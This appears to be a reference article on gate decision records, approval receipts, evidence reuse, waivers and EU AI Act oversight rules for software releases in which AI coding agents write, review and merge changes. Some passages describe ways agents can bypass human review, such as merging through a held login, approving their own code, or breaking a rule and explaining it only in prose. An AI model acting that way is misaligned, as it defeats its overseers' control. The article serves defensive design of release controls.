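# Gate Decision Records and Human Approval in AI-Driven Software Releases

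## Release pipelines, gates and approvals

A release pipeline is the automated sequence that builds, tests and deploys a change to software. A gate is a point in that sequence that a release cannot pass until it meets a stated condition, such as a clean test run or a responsible engineer's approval. A gate decision record stores the decision made at a gate, who made it, which rules applied, which version it covers and when it expires. Gates existed before AI-written software, but they have drawn new attention because coding agents, AI systems that edit code, run tools and submit changes with little step-by-step direction, now write many of the changes that reach them.

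### One change, from task to deployment

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice for shipping. The agent reads the codebase, edits two files and runs whatever tests it can reach. It saves the result as a commit, a snapshot of the code with an author's name, a short message and an identifier computed from the contents, called a digest. The digest changes if even one character of the code changes, so it is a good way to identify the exact version that a decision is about.

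The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to add its commit to the shared codebase, which starts the automated tests without anyone having to remember to run them. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (Sousa and Correia, 2026), a catalogue of common pipeline designs, calls this event-based triggering. Two other designs in the catalogue affect the records a pipeline leaves. Under "fail fast", the steps that depend on a failed step do not run, so a failure notice rarely lists everything that is wrong. Under the other, if the agent submits a second commit while the tests on the first are still running, the pipeline may cancel the older run. This saves computing time, but the first commit never gets a pass or fail result, and Sousa and Correia list the loss to later auditing among the drawbacks.

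Next, a colleague, an AI model or both review the proposed edits and either approve them or ask for changes. Merging adds the change to the main line of code, and a build turns that code into a package that computers can run. Many teams first test the package on staging, a copy of the live system. Deployment makes the package available to customers. If the shipping fix turns out to break gift vouchers, the team rolls back to the previous version.

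A gate can be placed at almost any of these points. The most familiar one comes before the merge, and another often comes between staging and the live system. Some come much earlier, such as when an agent must ask before it runs a risky command. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), Harjot Gill, who runs the code-review company CodeRabbit, says there used to be a gate before anyone wrote code, because engineering time was expensive and product managers filtered ideas first. Gill thinks that gate has gone and everything now piles up at review. He has an interest in this view because he sells review tools, but his economic argument is plausible.

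Sousa and Correia describe an approved way to bypass the usual pipeline, a "fast lane" for urgent repairs. Teams should use this separate, shorter pipeline very sparingly because some of the steps it skips protect security.

### Checks, approvals and gates

A check is a measurement, such as whether a commit passes every test in the suite. An approval is permission from someone with the authority to give it. A gate is the rule in the platform that keeps the merge button disabled until the check result or the approval arrives. Without a gate, checks and approvals don't stop anything. A company can have plenty of both and no gate if its engineers can merge past a failing test, or if "approval" means a thumbs-up in a chat channel that isn't connected to the pipeline.

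*Release Readiness and Go/No-Go*, the published release procedure of the online-shop software maker WooCommerce, separates measurement from approval. An automatic sweep of each pre-release version lists the extensions that the new version would break. All decisions are left to people on the release team, who must write down a verdict for each problem found.

At an automated gate, software makes the decision using fixed rules or an AI model, while at a human approval point the pipeline waits for a person to decide. An AI reviewer can provide either a check or an approval. Its comment on a pull request is only a check until somebody configures the platform to accept it as permission. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), a study of handing corporate review work to software, similarly separates an agent's proposal from the mechanism that puts it into effect. Ordinary software can block a decision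 that the agent has no authority to make. When it does, a clean final outcome is not evidence that the agent would have respected the limit without the block.

### The gate decision record

The record has four main parts. The first is the decision and the exact version it applies to, since an approval means little if nobody can tell which code the approver saw. The second is a named owner, the person who answers for the decision. The third is the criteria version, which identifies the edition of the rules the gate applied. A company that tightens its security rules in March, for example, will want to know which February releases passed under the old ones. The fourth is an expiry condition, a date or event (such as a new commit) after which the decision no longer authorizes a release.

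Evidence records accompany this core. They are stored check results tied to the exact inputs that produced them. Sometimes there is also a waiver, a recorded decision to release the software even though it does not meet one of the criteria.

At WooCommerce, each release has two named owners, a rotating release lead from engineering and a counterpart from the product side. The release candidate, the near-final version, spends at least 24 hours on staging. The owners then meet to confirm that the earlier verdicts still hold and to note any fixes merged since and whether they ran on staging. They post their decision (go, no-go, or go with conditions) and their names in a comment on the release's tracking page. For an urgent fix, a quick exchange in a chat channel replaces the meeting, but the owners still record the decision. The procedure doesn't mention a version number for the checklist or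 a date when a "go" expires. The missing version number probably does little harm, because each release's tracking page has its own copy of the checklist. The missing expiry date matters less than it would elsewhere, because the build comes after the decision.

Canale is stricter about rules and treats a gate as a contract that fixes in advance the permitted evidence, a versioned policy, the reviewer's mandate and the conditions for accepting a result. The result must contain one of five decisions, ranging from "go" through "rework" and "suspension" to "no-go", along with findings, required actions, supporting evidence and an authorization record. He versions the policy because a later version may justify a different decision on the same project without making the earlier one inconsistent. The contract must also specify whether the reviewer works from a frozen copy, repeats the affected checks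 or reopens the gate if documents change during a review. Canale offers his review sequences as examples and expects organizations to merge, split and reorder them.

### Where gates come from

The vocabulary of gates comes from product development. *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) presented the approach as a new tool for managing new products, and *The Stage-Gate Model*, a more recent overview by Cooper, dates the term's first appearance in print to 1988. A project moves through stages of work, with a gate before each stage that has defined deliverables, criteria and outputs. Senior managers, the "gatekeepers", choose between go, kill, hold and recycle. A "go" also commits budget and staff and sets the date of the next gate. Software gates have mostly dropped this commitment. Cooper's gatekeepers control the resources they release, so they lose something if they approve a project carelessly,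 whereas a reviewer who clicks "approve" on a pull request usually puts only their name to the decision.

Separation of duties is an older idea, familiar from bookkeeping, where the person who requests a payment should not also approve it. In software it became the rule that nobody merges a change without someone else's approval. Corporate IT applies the same principle through change approval boards, which are committees that meet to accept or refuse proposed changes to live systems.

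The closest precedent for the full gate decision record is the US federal "authorization to operate". Federal agencies must follow the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under this framework, a senior figure called the authorizing official decides whether the risk of running an information system is acceptable. Staff and deputies can prepare the analysis, but the official cannot delegate the decision to accept the risk. The written decision includes terms and conditions and a termination date. An IRS template sets the term at three years and lets the official change the termination date if concern about the system's security grows.

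The process also separates duties by using assessors, and the authorizing official determines how independent they must be. When a team fixes a weakness, the assessors add their new findings and leave the original results unchanged. If the official accepts a weakness instead, it stays in the assessment report and the organization keeps monitoring it.

An agency with mature monitoring may replace the termination date with "ongoing authorization", in which the official reviews the system's condition at a set frequency. An automated tool may then convey the terms of the decision, but NIST states that the official remains responsible and accountable for understanding and accepting the risk.

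| Part of the record | WooCommerce | Canale | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and version | Go, no-go or go with conditions, for one release | One of five decisions, with the state of the source documents | Authorized or not, for a whole system |
| Named owner | Release lead and product counterpart | Whoever holds the mandate | Authorizing official, who cannot delegate |
| Criteria version | No edition number; checklist kept with the release | Versioned policy | Controls described in the system's security and privacy plans |
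| Expiry condition | None stated | Rules for documents that change during review | Termination date or review frequency |

The federal model only partly fits a release pipeline. Under that model, an official authorizes a whole system and may do so for years, but a pipeline needs a decision on each change, and an active team merges many changes a day. No senior official could review each one with the care the framework calls for. A pipeline can still use the same form of decision, in which one person decides, states the conditions, and sets when the approval ends.

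### Answering for a decision

Putting someone's name on a record does not by itself make them accountable. The definition of accountability that fits best here comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on European government. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body entitled to judge. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be legal penalties or be imposed in every case, but they must be possible. Without that possibility, Bovens argues, the actor is only handing over information, without commitment.

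Transparency therefore does not ensure accountability, because even a perfect log of approvals makes no one accountable if no forum examines it. The definition also limits who can be the actor. Bovens has in mind individuals and organizations, so an AI reviewer can produce an explanation, but a person or a company has to answer for it. What the law requires of that person is a separate matter. Approvers account for their own conduct. An engineer who approved the shipping fix without reading it can still truthfully say "the tests passed and I was busy", though the forum may think poorly of that account.

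A release gate should stop bad releases, and a person should be able to answer for what it passes. A gate that meets one of these requirements may not meet the other. An automated gate might catch most faults while nobody in the company can explain why it let the rest through, and a conscientious official might take responsibility for every release but catch no faults. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic estimates in retrospect that if its AI model Claude had automatically reviewed every change, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai service. This estimate covers only fault detection and doesn't identify who would be accountable for the bugs the review missed.

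### What coding agents change

Estimates of how much code AI writes vary widely. Anthropic put Claude's share of the code merged into its own codebase at more than 80% in May 2026. Google reported in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve, up from 50% the previous fall. Both companies sell AI coding tools. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* bases its figure for the first quarter of 2026 on developers at more than 500 organizations, who estimated their own share. Self-estimates are a weak measure, but 30% is probably closer to ordinary practice at the time than the AI companies' figures.

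The volume of changes has also grown. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company thinks this overstates the real gain in productivity. The rise looks smaller outside the AI companies. Kerner reports that LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, with sponsorship from CodeRabbit. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. Review has not kept up. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that coding agents raise coding productivity but lengthen review times, so part of the gain never reaches finished software.

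Agents also make it harder to tell who wrote a change. An agent can work through the account of the engineer who started it, so the author's name on the commit may reveal little about who or what wrote the code. Outsiders who count agents' work rely on markers that the tools leave in their commits and pull requests. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) uses these markers to attribute 214.1 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to agents. But markers can disappear, as the one on pull requests from OpenAI's agent Codex did in November 2025. Amplifying's *Who Owns The Agents* warns that its count of Codex's current output is therefore too low. A gate that relies on such a marker to treat agents' changes differently from people's could likewise miss agents' changes if the marker disappeared.

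The same system may also write a change, test it and approve it. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, though 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging. Where approval depends on the agent's review, separation of duties exists in form only. There may be two accounts and two log entries, but the model can approve a fault because of the same mistaken assumption that led it to write the fault.

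Many organizations would struggle to fill in the criteria version. Only 14% of respondents reported clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, while 42% said their organizations leave this to each team. According to Gill, CodeRabbit ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review and tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for review lose that freedom until their record improves. This is a vendor's description of itself, but the scheme has a forum and a consequence in Bovens's sense, and both apply to the engineer behind the change, with no approver involved.

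LeadDev asked survey respondents who is accountable when one AI agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of those surveyed, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it.

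## What makes a gate decision valid

The person a company holds responsible for a release can answer for the decision only if others can later establish what the decision covered. A log entry such as "Alice approved" is not enough. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an entry doesn't identify the code Alice approved, the rules in force at the time or the route the change took through the pipeline.

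A log also cannot stop the next action. Before coding agents, the person who approved a merge usually held the login used to carry it out. Now the agent may hold that login while a person reviews the edits somewhere else, so the agent can merge without the review. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose giving the login instead to a small program that checks the approval record just before acting. That program needs a record with defined fields and a clear test of whether the record is still valid.

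### The fields and the failures they prevent

| Field | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Decision, with any conditions | A refused or conditional release later passes for an unconditional "go" |
| Exact version | An approval carries over to code that nobody reviewed |
| Target and scope | Permission to use the staging system serves for the live one |
| Named owner | Nobody has to explain the decision |
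| Criteria version | A release that met last year's rules appears to meet this year's |
| Reasons | Nobody can tell which rule decided the outcome, or how narrowly |
| Evidence records | A result from another version or another system supports the decision |
| Time of issue and expiry condition | An old approval authorizes a release after the facts have changed |
| Identifier and mark of use | One approval covers two deployments, or nobody can match it to either |

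Published designs agree on most of this list. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, specifies a gate that receives a set of measurements with the commit, the time and the actor, and returns "pass", "block" or "throttle". Each reason in the reply includes the measured value, the threshold and the rule's identifier, so a reader can see how close the measurement was to the threshold. The reply also includes digests of the supporting files, the identity of whoever signed them and an audit number. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a service that allows an agent's action, denies it or refers it to a person. The service stores the result of every rule, including those that didn't determine the outcome, and an identifier that links each request to its record. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, also addresses when an approval takes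 effect and who verifies it. It does not accept a spoken confirmation or an ordinary commit as a substitute for the record.

The version field is hard to get right because an approval may name a single file, such as the script that starts a deployment, even though the script reads many others. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, calls an approval sound if it binds every repository file that the run is configured to read, and exact if it binds no others. A digest of one file is sound only if the run reads no other repository files. A commit identifier is always sound, but even a typo correction in an unrelated file then invalidates the approval. A digest over a list of files is both sound and exact if the list contains all the files the run is configured to read and no others. Binding only one file is a practical problem because, in 20 public repositories, more than half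 of the commits that changed a file the run reads did not change the approved file.

For a pull request that somebody approves once, the whole commit is the safer choice. Standing permissions, such as permission for an agent to run a certain script for the next month, depend on the list instead, because the next edit would end a permission tied to the whole commit.

### Approval as a receipt

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, treat an approval as a receipt that one action uses up. They developed the method for the coding agents that work on MewDesign, a commercial design product. A receipt has seven fields: actor, action, target, version, scope, time of issue and whether an action has already consumed it. If *r* is the receipt and *G* is the state of the project when the action is about to happen, then:

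valid(*r*, *G*) ⇔ trusted(*r*.actor) ∧ *r*.target = target(*G*) ∧ *r*.version = H(*G*) ∧ allowed(*r*.action, *r*.scope) ∧ ¬*r*.consumed ∧ fresh(*r*, *G*)

The sign ⇔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and H(*G*) is the identifier of the latest commit. All six conditions must hold.

- Trusted actor: the approver is on a configured list. An agent that isn't on the list cannot approve its own work, however confidently it reports success.
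- Target: the receipt names the same work item and environment as the action. A grant for the test system does not authorize production.
- Exact version: the approved commit is still the latest one. If an agent adds a commit, the receipt lapses, even though the pull request and its title look the same as before.
- Scope: the requested action lies within what the approver allowed. This guards against an agent that takes a broad goal as permission to touch other things.
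- Not consumed: no earlier action has used the receipt. Schedulers and networks repeat requests, and without this condition a repeated request could deploy twice.
- Fresh: the receipt has not expired, and none of the events that cancel this kind of approval has occurred.

The receipt has no field for the criteria version, so a change in the criteria cancels an approval only if somebody has listed it among the cancelling events under "fresh". The time limit is also defined under "fresh", because the receipt records when the approver issued it but not when it expires.

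There are also two practical gaps. A new commit can arrive between the check and the merge, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge. The "trusted actor" condition also tests only the account. Pang and colleagues' own automation writes to GitHub through a person's account, which can obscure who wrote a comment or a commit. In such a setup, the condition is only as reliable as the separation between what the person and the software can each do with the account.

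A release also needs more than approval. Pang and colleagues keep separate evidence records, each with a claim, an artifact, a version, a verifier, a result and a time. A task can close only if every required claim has a passing record for the latest commit. Evidence for one claim does not prove another. For example, a server's acceptance of a deployment request is evidence that the request arrived, but not that customers are now using the new version.

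### When a check result still counts

Requiring fresh results for each commit is simple but expensive, so teams reuse old ones. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, work out when reuse is safe. Their definitions are for pipelines that build AI models but fit other software equally well.

In their model, a policy lists the mandatory checks for each level of risk. For each check, the policy sets a contract: the inputs the check depends on, the maximum age of its results and the keys that may sign them. A candidate is a proposed release. An evidence record is valid for a candidate if it meets six conditions:

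1. Its signature comes from a key that the policy authorizes for this particular check.
2. It names the check's current contract, by digest.
3. Its deployment context (intended use, setting and risk level) matches the candidate's.
4. It lists exactly the inputs that the contract declares, and the digest of each one matches the candidate's version.
5. It is no older than the maximum age.
6. Its result is a pass.

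Each condition guards against one way that evidence can go wrong. The signature reveals if somebody changed a failing result to a pass. The key must also be authorized, so a development team cannot certify its own work, even with a genuine signature. The context condition stops a team from reusing a result from another deployment, and the digests stop it from presenting last week's result for this week's data.

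A candidate is admissible if it names the active policy and has a valid record for every check that is mandatory at its risk level. A team could shorten the list of checks by declaring a low risk level, so Mukhopadhyay and Nalla make the risk classification itself a mandatory check, with signed evidence tied to the context. If the team changes the declared level, that evidence no longer matches.

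They then prove two propositions. The first, decision equivalence, is that reusing the valid records and running only the remaining mandatory checks gives the same release decision as running every mandatory check afresh. This holds under four assumptions: the contracts declare every input that can affect a result, digests (or an agreed rule of equivalence) identify each input, the checks are deterministic, and the gate applies the admissibility rule.

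If a check has no valid record, both methods run it. If it has one, the digests match, so no declared input has changed. By the first assumption, undeclared inputs can't affect the result, and a deterministic check gives the same result for the same inputs, so a rerun would have produced the same pass. The gate then applies the same rule to the same results, so both methods lead to the same decision.

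Determinism is a demanding assumption when an AI model does the checking, because the model may approve a change on one run and object to it on the next. The proposition covers this variation only if both methods use the same statistical rule to turn the model's answers into a decision.

The second proposition, planner independence, is that a fault in the software that chooses which checks to run (the planner) cannot cause the release of a candidate that lacks valid evidence for a mandatory check. This follows from the definition of admissibility, which refers to the candidate, the active policy and the evidence, but not to the planner's output. A faulty planner can only waste computing time or hold up a good release. Many pipelines lack this protection because they release whenever all the scheduled jobs pass, so they can release a candidate without a security scan if the scheduler leaves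 the scan out.

### Dependencies that nobody declared

Suppose the online shop has a test that compares its shipping charges with a file of carrier prices. The contract for the test lists the shop's code but not the price file. If the carrier raises its prices and someone updates the file, the test would fail if it were run again. But every digest the gate compares is unchanged, so the stored pass still meets all six conditions and the gate releases the software.

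The gate compares only the inputs in the contract, which don't include the price file, so it receives the same data whether or not the prices change. Making the gate stricter would therefore not help. Better signatures would not help either, because the record is authentic and accurately describes a test against the old prices. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found that reuse of outdated results, as in this case, affected 31% of the 714 public pipelines they replayed.

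They suggest three defences, all of which work outside the gate. Software can trace which files a check uses and add them to the contract. The planner can rerun everything when a change touches a file that no contract lists, although this would miss the price file if another check declared it. Or the pipeline can rerun a random share of the reused checks and compare the results. If it reruns a share ρ, a faulty declaration that matters in *n* releases goes undetected with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. At 10%, a fault has about a 12% chance of going undetected through 20 such releases, and the first few of those releases will probably have gone out on bad evidence.

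Tying evidence to the whole commit, as Pang and colleagues do, would have caught the change in this example if the price file was in the repository. It would not catch a change to a price list that the test fetches from the carrier's website. It also requires many more reruns.

### Five ways for a decision to expire

Expiry after a set time is the familiar kind and in some ways the crudest. A scan for known security flaws becomes less informative even if nobody changes the code, because researchers keep finding flaws in the libraries it uses. No event in the pipeline marks these discoveries, so teams use a time limit instead, based on a guess about how fast conditions outside the pipeline change.

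Checking for a new commit requires no such guess, because it only involves comparing identifiers. However, a trivial edit has the same effect as a dangerous one.

The designs differ on which policy applies if the criteria change during a release. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla require the candidate to match the policy that is active at release. Bindschaedler and colleagues fix the policy version when the release process begins and use it throughout. *Janus* (2026), a system for recording what agents do, evaluates each run under the policy by which it was admitted and records that version with every verdict. Fixing the version makes a decision reproducible and keeps the rules from changing during a review. But if a company tightens its rules because of an attack, it presumably wants the new rules to apply to releases already in progress. The active policy is therefore the safer test when the process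 takes two weeks, though fixed criteria are reasonable when it takes an hour.

If an AI model does the checking, it is part of the criteria too. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) requires a model's scores to be compared with human judgements before they can influence a release. That validation covers only the exact model version, instructions and passing score used in the comparison. Suppliers can change a hosted model without notice, so a company that doesn't track the version may keep relying on a validation that no longer applies.

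A decision also expires when its context changes. An approval for a test with staff does not cover a launch to customers, even if the code is identical.

The fifth kind is use. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow an approval record to authorize one action in one process. If the connection fails and the program tries again, it sends a key derived from the record so that the receiving system can recognize the repeat. To reuse a decision in a later process, the system writes a new record that points to the original. The policy version must be the same, the reviewer's authority must still be current, and the relevant circumstances must match. For pull requests, this means the same repository, the same edits after standardizing the format, and identical check results. The new record cannot be the source for further reuse, so every reused decision points directly to one made by a person or by an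 automated rule that the policy permits.

### Approvals that cover one kind of risk

An approval is limited in what it covers as well as in how long it lasts. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) objects to treating "human in the loop" as a single safeguard. Someone who confirms that a report reproduces its figures correctly has not agreed to send it to a client. Each approval in Liu's design therefore names the type of decision, the approver's role, the exact version and the time. Liu's example is a field specialist's "fidelity review" of the third version of a report. Nobody can reuse that approval for a different document or risk unless a stated policy allows it.

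Liu also ranks approvals by reach on two scales. One runs from a single observation to a commitment for a whole project, and the other from a single field in a document to publication. An approval authorizes an action only if the action falls within its reach on both scales, so permission to publish one file doesn't cover the full release. Someone with the right role can grant wider authority, but only in a new record.

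In the shop, a security engineer might approve the shipping fix as safe from attack while a lawyer approves the new wording of the delivery terms. Their approvals on the pull request would satisfy a rule that requires any two approvals. Under typed approval, the gate also requires a decision on whether the charges are right, which neither person has given.

### Waivers

Waivers, which allow a release despite a failed criterion, need limits too. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a system that added waivers after an agent in an early trial broke a rule and explained why in prose, where no gate would detect it. Anyone, including an agent, can request a waiver, but only a person can grant one, and that person must name an owner and an end date. After that date, the waiver blocks the gate until somebody deliberately renews it or fixes the problem. While a waiver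 is open, the affected part of the software cannot count as verified.

*Engineering as Code* (2026), which applies software methods to engineering design, proposes a fuller record: the rule, the objects affected, the scope, the justification, the requester, the approver, an end date and any extra checks the waiver requires. Its example exempts two equipment racks from a floor rule because of the existing building's column grid, but calls for a heat simulation and a site survey. If those checks fail, the team has to reconsider the waiver. This design is still planned, and the working prototype can only skip a rule or reduce it to a warning. The end date is also optional, which seems a mistake, because a waiver without one changes the rule indefinitely for the objects it covers, without the scrutiny that a change to the rule would get.

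A waiver should not change the failed result. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) makes approvals and evidence separate requirements, so a signature cannot turn a failed obligation into a pass. Canale requires the original finding to stay open after a conditional approval until separate evidence shows that the team has resolved it. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's model has no waivers, so a candidate with a failed mandatory check is inadmissible no matter who signs for it. A company that wanted waivers under that model would have to write them into the policy, where each one would be traceable because it would change the policy's digest.

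### From many results to one decision

A gate usually has to turn mixed results into a single answer, and averaging them is dangerous. Liu describes a package with no completed files and four known gaps that received 100 points and a "professional report" rating. He requires every mandatory condition to hold before the quality score counts.

The AGO gate that Zeloni and colleagues describe has a more detailed set of rules. An IT consulting firm uses it to assess systems that answer questions from a client's documents. The gate runs a set of test questions and applies several measures to each answer. A versioned profile assigns every measure one of three modes: "observe", "review" or "block". The gate then classifies each test question:

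- If there are no results, the question is "not evaluable".
- If a blocking measure fails, the decision is "block". The same applies to a fixed list of critical failures, such as leaked personal data, whatever mode the profile gives them.
- If a review measure fails, the decision is "manual review".
- Otherwise the decision is "promote", even if measures in "observe" mode failed.

One blocked question blocks the whole version. If no question can be evaluated, the version cannot be evaluated either. If some questions need review or lack results, the version goes to a person. A version gets "promote" only if every question does. For example, a version with 199 good answers gets "block" if the 200th leaks a customer's address, and "manual review" if the 200th result is missing. Missing evidence never counts as a pass. It is not scored as zero either, because a reader could not tell that zero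 from a measured one. If the AI model that scores the answers returns something unusable, the gate marks the measure as failed and sends the case to a person.

A second, statistical test compares the new version with the old one. Because test sets are small, the observed pass rate is an imprecise estimate of the true rate. Zeloni and colleagues start by treating every true pass rate as equally likely and update this with the results. After 27 passes in 30, for example, the true rate probably lies between 74% and 96%. The gate calculates such a range for each category of question, combines the categories, and estimates the probability that the new version is worse than the old one by more than three percentage points. By default, the gate returns "block" if this probability is 80% or more, "manual review" if it is at least 50% but below 80%, and "promote" if it is lower.

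These defaults are lenient enough that this test would pass a version with a 49% chance of being noticeably worse. Much of a gate's strictness therefore depends on a few numbers that most people will never look at. However, passing this test cannot override a block from the other rules, and a client can set lower limits.

### A worked example

For the shipping fix, a security scan of the commit passes on Sunday at 13:00. Under the shop's rules, scan results are valid for 24 hours. On Monday at 09:00, when the scan is 20 hours old, the release lead approves the same commit for one deployment to the live shop within the next 48 hours.

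The deployment starts on Monday at 15:00. The approval is six hours old and is valid until Wednesday at 09:00, but the scan is 26 hours old, which is too old, so the gate holds the release.

The release could go out only during the four hours from 09:00 to 13:00 on Monday, because the earliest expiry among the required records sets the limit. Anyone who looked only at the approval would have expected two days. A useful record would display the earliest expiry time.

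To proceed, the team reruns the scan. If it passes at 15:40, the deployment can go ahead under the original approval, because the receipt formula doesn't refer to the scan. A company might reasonably want a stricter rule. If the release lead relied on Sunday's scan when she approved the change, and the new scan passes with three new warnings, she should probably see them.

Three variations, each with an attempt before the scan expires, show the other kinds of expiry at work.

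| Event on Monday | Next attempt | Approval | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adds a commit at 10:00 | 11:00 | Void | Void if the commit changes a declared input |
| The security team adds third-party libraries to the scan's declared inputs at 10:00 | 11:00 | Valid, unless changed criteria cancel it | Void under the active policy; valid if the process fixed the old one |
| The team deploys at 11:00 and rolls back at 11:30 | 12:00 | Used | Valid for another hour |

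Suppose that the new commit only corrects a help page, and the scan's contract lists program code but not help pages. The scan result remains valid, but the approval does not, because it names the whole commit. The release lead has to approve again, even if the correction is a single comma. This is irritating, but otherwise software would decide which edits are too small for her to see.

When the criteria change, the two approaches to policy versions produce opposite results for the same commit at the same minute. Neither result is an error, so the shop has to choose an approach beforehand and record the choice.

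For the second deployment, the code, rules and scan are unchanged, and the approval would have had 45 hours left. But the first deployment went badly enough that the team rolled it back, and the release lead didn't know that when she approved. A fresh approval gives her the chance to ask why. The reuse rule of Bindschaedler and colleagues might not give her that chance, because the rollback would not change the edits or check results that the system compares. They say that reuse is safe only if the comparison includes everything relevant to the decision or a separate check covers whatever it omits, so here the shop would have to add the deployment history.

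### What the models take for granted

All of these tests depend on attackers and agents being unable to forge the records or go around the gate. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla assume that the signing keys are safe, that authorized checkers report what they measured, and that nobody can tamper with the gate's code or the policy. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that the agent cannot reach the login used to carry out the release, since an agent that can reach it does not need to forge an approval. Sousa and Correia add that only authorized developers should be able to remove or bypass a gate. Signing systems can protect a record after it is created, but not against someone who misuses a valid key.

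The criteria also have to be sound, because a gate enforces whatever threshold it is given. Catapang warns that organizations may set permissive thresholds to avoid blocking their own releases. He would require a written justification and an independent review of each threshold. Canale wants the responsible owners to approve every policy version and exception. Both measures rely on the judgment of people who may be under the same pressure to release.

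Finally, the models assume a competent owner who looked at the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their contract does not show the reviewer decided correctly, and Sousa and Correia warn that pressure to ship can reduce an approval gate to rubber-stamping. If the release lead opened the pull request at 08:59 on Monday and approved it at 09:00, her receipt would still satisfy all six of Pang's conditions.

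## What laws and regulators require of approvers

Whether a release lead's one-minute approval satisfies the law depends mostly on what her company sells and to whom. The main questions about each set of rules are whether a person must approve each release, whether a named person must be responsible for the process, and what records the company must keep and for how long. Only the rules for medical devices come close to requiring a person to approve every release. Most of the others require a company to control its changes, and several make senior executives responsible for that control.

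### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who can get credit. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Neither annex lists coding agents, so these rules don't cover the agent that corrects the online shop's shipping charges. If an agent edits a bank's credit-scoring system, however, the rules do cover that system. Annex III also includes AI that evaluates workers, so a tool that rates engineers by the defects they introduce might be high-risk even if the code it reviews is not.

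Most duties fall on "providers", who develop a system and put it on the market, and "deployers", who use it in their work. A deployer in this sense is, for example, a hospital or a bank, not the engineer who deploys a release.

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against over-relying on its output, override that output and stop the system safely. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act does not make those people personally liable, and the provider or deployer pays any fine.

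The record-keeping rule in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that others can trace risks and substantial modifications and monitor how it operates. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Only logs for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, have to identify people, and they must show who verified the results.

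*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough for compliance, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or from the way people exercise oversight. This is a demanding reading of Article 12, which lists only events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring. But the omission is real, since a complete log of this kind could still fail to show whether the overseer looked at anything.

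None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III uses in August 2026, but the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

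A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A single release could therefore bring an old system under the Act, and its provider will want a record of which release did so.

### Does Article 14 require approval of every deployment?

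Some compliance guides maintain that Article 14 requires a person to approve each deployment. Standard Intelligence says the oversight requirement "applies to the deployment decision itself", so even a routine change needs a person's explicit approval. It argues that exposing people to a modified system is a consequential decision, which a qualified person should make with all the evidence in view. *All Four Gates Passed Requirement*, another unofficial guide, agrees and adds that companies cannot fully automate the deployment of high-risk AI. It also limits each approval to 48 hours, a figure that is not in Article 14.

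The wording of the article doesn't support this interpretation. It concerns oversight "during the period in which they are in use", and it lists powers that an overseer exercises over a running system. It requires human confirmation in advance in only one case. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The legislators evidently knew how to require prior human approval and could have required it for deployments, but didn't.

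Under other articles, a provider must complete a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements) before it puts a high-risk system on the market. It must also have procedures for managing modifications. A substantial modification needs a new assessment, but a routine update does not.

A better argument for the guides is that the overseer can decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, which plausibly includes refusing a new version. But this power does not require the overseer to approve an update before it is deployed, and an overseer could have it over a pipeline that deploys automatically.

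A duty to approve can also arise indirectly. Providers may specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and deployers must follow the instructions for use. If those instructions require a person to approve each update, a hospital that lets updates install automatically breaches Article 26. This duty depends on the provider's instructions, so it is not a general rule either.

The guides' claim is therefore sensible advice for many high-risk systems but wrong as a statement of law. The amended Act directs the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and on Article 26, which may complicate this conclusion. In May, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) described a Commission draft that covered only which systems are high-risk, with guidance on the obligations still to come.

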